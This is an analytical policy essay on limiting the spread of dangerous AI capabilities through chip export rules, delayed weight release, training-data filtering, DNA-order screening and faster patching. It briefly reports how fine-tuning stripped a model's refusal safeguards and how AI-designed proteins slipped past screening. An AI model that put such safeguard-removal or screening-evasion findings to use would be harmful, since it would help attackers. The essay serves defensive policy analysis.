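If ten developers would each publish after five years on average (λ = 0.2), the average wait for the first publication is six months. If two of them agree not to publish, the wait grows by only about six weeks. With eight signatories it is two and a half years, and a ninth doubles it to five. This calculation assumes that the developers are equally likely to publish, act independently and keep their promises, but it illustrates why a nearly complete agreement can be worth much more than one that covers half the field.

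### Chips and rented computing

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and few places have that many. According to Epoch AI data cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%.

American companies need a licence to send advanced chips to China. Since November 2023 they have also needed one to send the chips to Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries in other countries, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in somebody else's data centre. The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop such rentals from getting around the chip controls, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access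 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The Bureau probably lacks the power to license remote access directly, so the rule regulates the chips. Anyone who exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the operations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about

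12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The count covers a single data centre or several that work together over a network. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

The threshold mainly restricts training large new models and serving them to many customers. It does very little to restrict people who run or adapt models that are already public. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as the H100. Those chips come to 32 million units, well over the threshold. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) reports that the further training that turned V3 into R1 used 512 H800s and cost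 $294,000. That is only 8 million units. Hyperstack's cluster for running Kimi K3 reached about 4% of the threshold.

The best evidence so far of the rule's effect is a forecast. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot wants the rule changed, so it has a reason to give a pessimistic estimate, but this one is plausible.

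A rough calculation shows what this would do to the capability lag. If a company publishes every *I* months, and each model is *L* months behind the frontier when its weights appear, its newest model is on average

*L* + *I*/2

months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after the closed model it matched. With *L* at five, going from a six-month interval to a year raises Moonshot AI's average lag from eight months to eleven. Its models might also be weaker on release, which would add to this. But other companies could publish in the meantime, so the lag for open models generally would grow by less.

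Z.ai has also had to delay GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American developers' better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an updated version of its existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says design changes let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is true, a shortage of chips is also pushing Chinese developers to build models that need fewer chips.

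Some chips get past export controls too. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, until American prosecutors broke it up. That is less than 1% of what China's largest technology companies spent on AI in 2025, though nobody knows how much smuggling went undetected. The American government has also loosened its rules. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 it began to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

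*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind. If computing power alone determined the lag, a twentyfold gap would put China about 16 months behind at the growth rates used earlier for the access and performance effects. The measured lags are far shorter.

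A lack of chips may even encourage companies to publish their models. A developer without enough chips to serve many users while it trains its next model can still become well known by letting other people run the current one. Stricter chip controls could therefore make Chinese models weaker, or their releases less frequent, without making the models less open.

Gomes would build the controls into the chips themselves. A chip could give an inspector proof of what kind of work it was doing, or block large jobs that had not been approved. This could help monitor big training runs, but chips without these controls would remain in use for many years, and a monitoring system in every chip would also threaten people's privacy.

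### Weights before release

A developer can limit who uses a model until it publishes the weights, and until then a government has a single, identifiable company to deal with. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers publish a model's weights only after showing that they can manage its risks. Some models would go to vetted users first. However, developers and governments have no common standard for deciding which models are safe enough to publish.

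A control at this point also depends on the company's ability to prevent theft. If the company succeeds, the restriction lasts until a rival publishes something equally capable.

### Training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Most safeguards instead teach a model to refuse requests, and further training easily removes them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI hosted that model and could have withdrawn the training service, but nobody can stop people from further training a model whose weights they have downloaded.

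In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents about biological threats. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about those threats and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

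The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models were still resistant after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with existing safeguards that developers add after the main training.

That is a good result for open-weight models, but it has two important limits. The filtered models could still use the dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so someone with the right papers, or a search tool that finds them, could supply what the filtering removed. The models were also much smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer more of the missing facts from related ones.

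Filtering probably works best for specialised facts. Finding a flaw in a program is close to ordinary programming, so a developer could hardly remove that skill without making the model worse at writing software.

Some biological models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model from 2025, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans and restored some of the missing ability. They could do this because the sequences were in public databases.

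*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a 2026 proposal in *Science*, would therefore restrict some new data before anyone publishes it. It would sort data into five levels, like the safety levels for laboratories. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest rules would cover measurements that connect a dangerous virus's genes to properties such as how easily it spreads. Few laboratories can safely make such measurements, so there are few to persuade. The proposal can't do much about data that is already public, and some restrictions would slow work on vaccines.

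### Research methods

A new training method is harder to guard than model weights, because an employee can remember the main idea and take it to another company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states could check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. It lists 28 possible measures, including interviews with researchers, rewards for whistleblowers, inspectors inside AI companies, and review of papers before publication.

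Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that researchers developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The November rule's threshold is about 95 times that amount, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster as small as eight H100s.

But an idea that works on eight chips may fail in a large model, and testing it at full scale is harder to hide. There are also few people to monitor, since Scher puts the number of researchers able to advance the frontier in the thousands or tens of thousands. If AI systems take over this work, the small number of researchers will no longer make monitoring easier, because people can copy the systems and run them somewhere else.

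### Guarding the later steps

Someone who designs a dangerous virus or toxin on a computer still has to make it. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Screening DNA orders only works if nearly every supplier does it. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus, each harmless on its own, from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A buyer can avoid screening by finding one careless supplier, much as an AI developer can avoid restrictions by working in one permissive country.

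AI can also help a buyer disguise an order. Scientists at Microsoft and several partners used AI tools to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 dangerous proteins, and found in 2025 that some screening programs missed many of them. After suppliers improved those programs, the programs caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the researchers could only estimate which variants would work.

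Even a 97% catch rate may not stop somebody who can keep trying. If a buyer orders ten variants, and the program judges each independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

But the supplier would almost certainly catch most of the others. If it only declines the order, the buyer can go elsewhere, but if it reports the buyer and other suppliers hear about it, ten attempts are far riskier than one. So governments should require suppliers to screen orders and to share and follow up suspicious ones. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory would need the same checks built in.

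For cyberattacks, the equivalent is installing patches before attackers can use them. If an attacker needs *a* days to turn a published fix into an exploit, and a user takes *d* days to install it, the user is exposed for

max(0, *d* − *a*)

days. When attackers needed a month, a hospital that took three weeks was safe from this kind of attack. With GLM-5.3 needing about two days, the same hospital is exposed for 19. To get back to zero, it would have to install patches almost immediately, and many hospitals can't do that without first replacing old machines or testing each patch on them. Governments could pay for this work without persuading any other country to join in.

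### Could China and the United States agree on open releases?

An agreement between China and the United States would cover most of the companies able to train a frontier model. It would mainly have to restrict the Chinese companies, because they have released the strongest open-weight models since 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told a conference in Shanghai, "We must … encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

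Other signs suggest that China may restrict the strongest releases. The options discussed at the Commerce Ministry's meetings with Chinese developers went as far as barring public release, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Officials at the meetings also suggested treating leaks and theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law, Cheung and Wang write. CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* in October that the draft export controls could mark a shift away from China's support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted the draft as a warning that the government could stop open releases, though it was not doing so yet. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to remain downloadable.

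Chinese legal scholars have proposed ways to do this. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic models, but the government would review frontier models before release, and models important to national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publishing any model whose weights could help people find security flaws or make biological or chemical weapons. Taken literally, this ban would have blocked the release of GLM-5.3.

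Chinese companies have had a mixed record since then. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted model, which Webster thinks was probably for commercial reasons. It then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. In August, Webster asked whether officials would accept an open model as capable as Mythos. Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro in November, after the ministry had proposed its controls, and British testers found it comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. So the government has apparently accepted that level of risk, at least for now.

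China has several reasons to let its companies publish model weights. Open models help these companies attract users abroad who would not trust a service hosted in China. They also let Chinese banks, government offices and the military run models on their own machines, where no foreign company can cut them off. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to threaten it and the United States already has stronger models. That argument gets weaker as smaller models improve.

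Webster expects Chinese officials to step in only if the security risks outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or a laboratory demonstration that AI could help make a new pathogen, might persuade them. He adds that American companies will probably encounter new dangers first because their models are ahead, and that Chinese officials may be counting on this to warn them. Chinese models lag by only a few months, so officials would have only that long to act.

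The United States isn't pressing for general limits on open releases either. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and the voluntary review leaves them out. Hall wrote in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Presidents Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI safety when they met in September. If the United States asked China to close its models, the request would also look self-interested, because American companies sell the main closed alternatives.

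If the two countries did agree, each could easily see whether the other's companies had published a forbidden model, but by then it would be too late to recall the copies. For the agreement to be useful, both governments would have to test models before release, using a shared definition of what is too dangerous. They would also have to trust each other's tests, or let inspectors repeat them without giving them a chance to steal the weights. The agreement would have to cover security too, because one side could deliberately let a model leak and deny responsibility.

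Limiting publication would still be much easier to verify than limiting research. To detect secret research, Scher suggests short-notice inspections like those the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. No country has ever requested one under the convention, which is a reason to doubt that China or the United States would let the other search its AI laboratories.

### Do restrictions mostly move the risk elsewhere?

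Some critics say that restrictions push people towards unmonitored suppliers. Gomes expects people to turn to foreign services, smuggled chips and models run on their own machines if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, broad export controls could also move activity to other jurisdictions and make models harder to track. The computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

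The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* uses the order against Fable and Mythos as an example. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and Z.ai's founder expressed regret at the sudden restriction of certain frontier models. The timing was good publicity, but Z.ai must have trained the model long before the order, so the release shows that a substitute already existed, not that the order created one.

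Whether this argument is right depends on how much monitoring a restriction gives up. Suppose a provider of a hosted model stops a share *m* of attempts at misuse. A new restriction then cuts off all these users. A share *s* of them give up, and the others switch to an equally good model that nobody monitors. Successful misuse falls from 1 − *m* to 1 − *s*, so the restriction helps only if

*s* > *m*

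If the provider was stopping 80 of every 100 attempts and half the users give up when they lose access, the restriction raises successes from 20 to 50. Nobody monitors the users of open weights, so *m* is close to zero and withholding the file helps even if only a few people give up. The argument is therefore strong against cutting whole countries off from well-monitored hosted models, but much weaker against delaying the release of weights.

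The case for delay is that it gives people time to prepare. Just Security accepts that export controls may provide time but thinks they can no longer determine who leads in AI. The value of that time depends on how quickly people use it, and if nobody does, the delay only postpones the harm. If organisations take six months on average to protect themselves against a new ability, and a constant share of those still unprotected finish each month, about 57% are ready after five months and 74% after eight. The extra three months would therefore protect about one in six of all organisations from an attacker who could otherwise have reached them.

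Delay also harms people who would have used the ability well. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Open-weight models are one of the few ways for other countries to use advanced AI without sending their data abroad. Delaying a release by a few months harms these countries less than refusing it permanently. Repeated delays would still keep them permanently behind, but would do the same to attackers who depended on open models.

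Delay seems worthwhile when misuse would be severe, defenders have a specific task to finish, and most honest users can use the capability through a hosted service in the meantime. It is a poor policy if officials have no plan for using the extra months.

### Five cases

The table gives an answer to each question for five capabilities, and a verdict on whether to restrict each one, delay its spread or prepare for it.

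| Capability | Equal public? | Who could make one? | Scarce inputs | Usable without the file? | Later step to guard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability already in open models | Yes | Several companies already have | Chips, for the largest models | Yes, but the file is out | Unpatched computers | Prepare |
| An unreleased frontier model | Not yet | A few companies | Thousands of chips | Yes | Depends on the misuse | Delay |
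| Image generators that can make abusive imagery | Yes | Almost anyone, from public models | None | Yes, but the files are out | Sharing the images | Prepare |
| Biological design tools | Partly | Specialist laboratories | Data on dangerous viruses | Yes | Making the DNA | Restrict |
| A training method known to a few laboratories | No | Other strong laboratories, within months | Chips, to prove it at scale | Yes, by offering only the model | Large training runs | Delay |

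Nobody can remove hacking ability from models people have already downloaded. A government could require companies that rent out chips to check their customers, but an attack that costs $42 in computing won't stand out from ordinary use. It would do better to spend money on faster patching and on paying people to fix the flaws that defenders find. A government can still usefully restrict the next, more capable model, since its release would give attackers abilities they don't already have.

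Withholding an unreleased frontier model can only delay access to its capabilities, because rivals will probably publish an equally capable model within about half a year. Meanwhile, the developer can offer the model as a hosted service and give defenders early access. Most users lose little if the developer withholds the weights for longer, since they can use the hosted version, but hospitals and others with confidential data may need their own copy. If the model is so dangerous that a half-year delay isn't enough, only an agreement with the other likely publishers would keep its capabilities restricted.

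Image generators are the hardest of the five to control. They run on home computers, and users can easily adapt them. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found over 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight generator. Cleaning that dataset improves only the models trained on it afterwards. When the company Runway took its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face in 2024, other people's copies remained available.

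Even as these generators spread, governments can prosecute people who make or share abusive images and require websites to remove them. Since May 2026, American platforms have had to remove nonconsensual sexual images of real people within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. Sites that host the generators can also delete versions trained specifically to make abusive images. These measures do nothing about images that stay on one person's computer, and the person shown may be severely harmed before a website acts.

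Most biological design tools are useful and safe to publish. In 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe examined 57 tools in detail and put 13 in the group that most needed action. Eight of the 13 were already fully open, so it is too late to restrict those. Restriction makes sense for new tools that need data on how dangerous viruses work. Few laboratories produce that data, developers can let vetted scientists use a tool without giving them the weights, and anyone who designs something with the tool usually has to order DNA to make it. Controls can therefore be placed on the data, on access to the tool and on DNA orders, and an attacker would have to get past all three. No other case in the table has this many places for a control. Controlling the data is the most urgent, because the restriction will fail if the laboratories publish it.

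A company can easily keep a training method from the public but will struggle to keep it from rivals, who took only months to follow OpenAI's o1. Delaying the spread of a method would be especially worthwhile if it let developers train powerful models with far fewer chips, because it would also weaken every control that depends on chips. The company could limit who knows the details and tell its government privately, as the AI companies did with the cryptographic weaknesses. Secrecy would also keep the method from outside researchers who might find its dangers, so the company should let some of them examine it in confidence.
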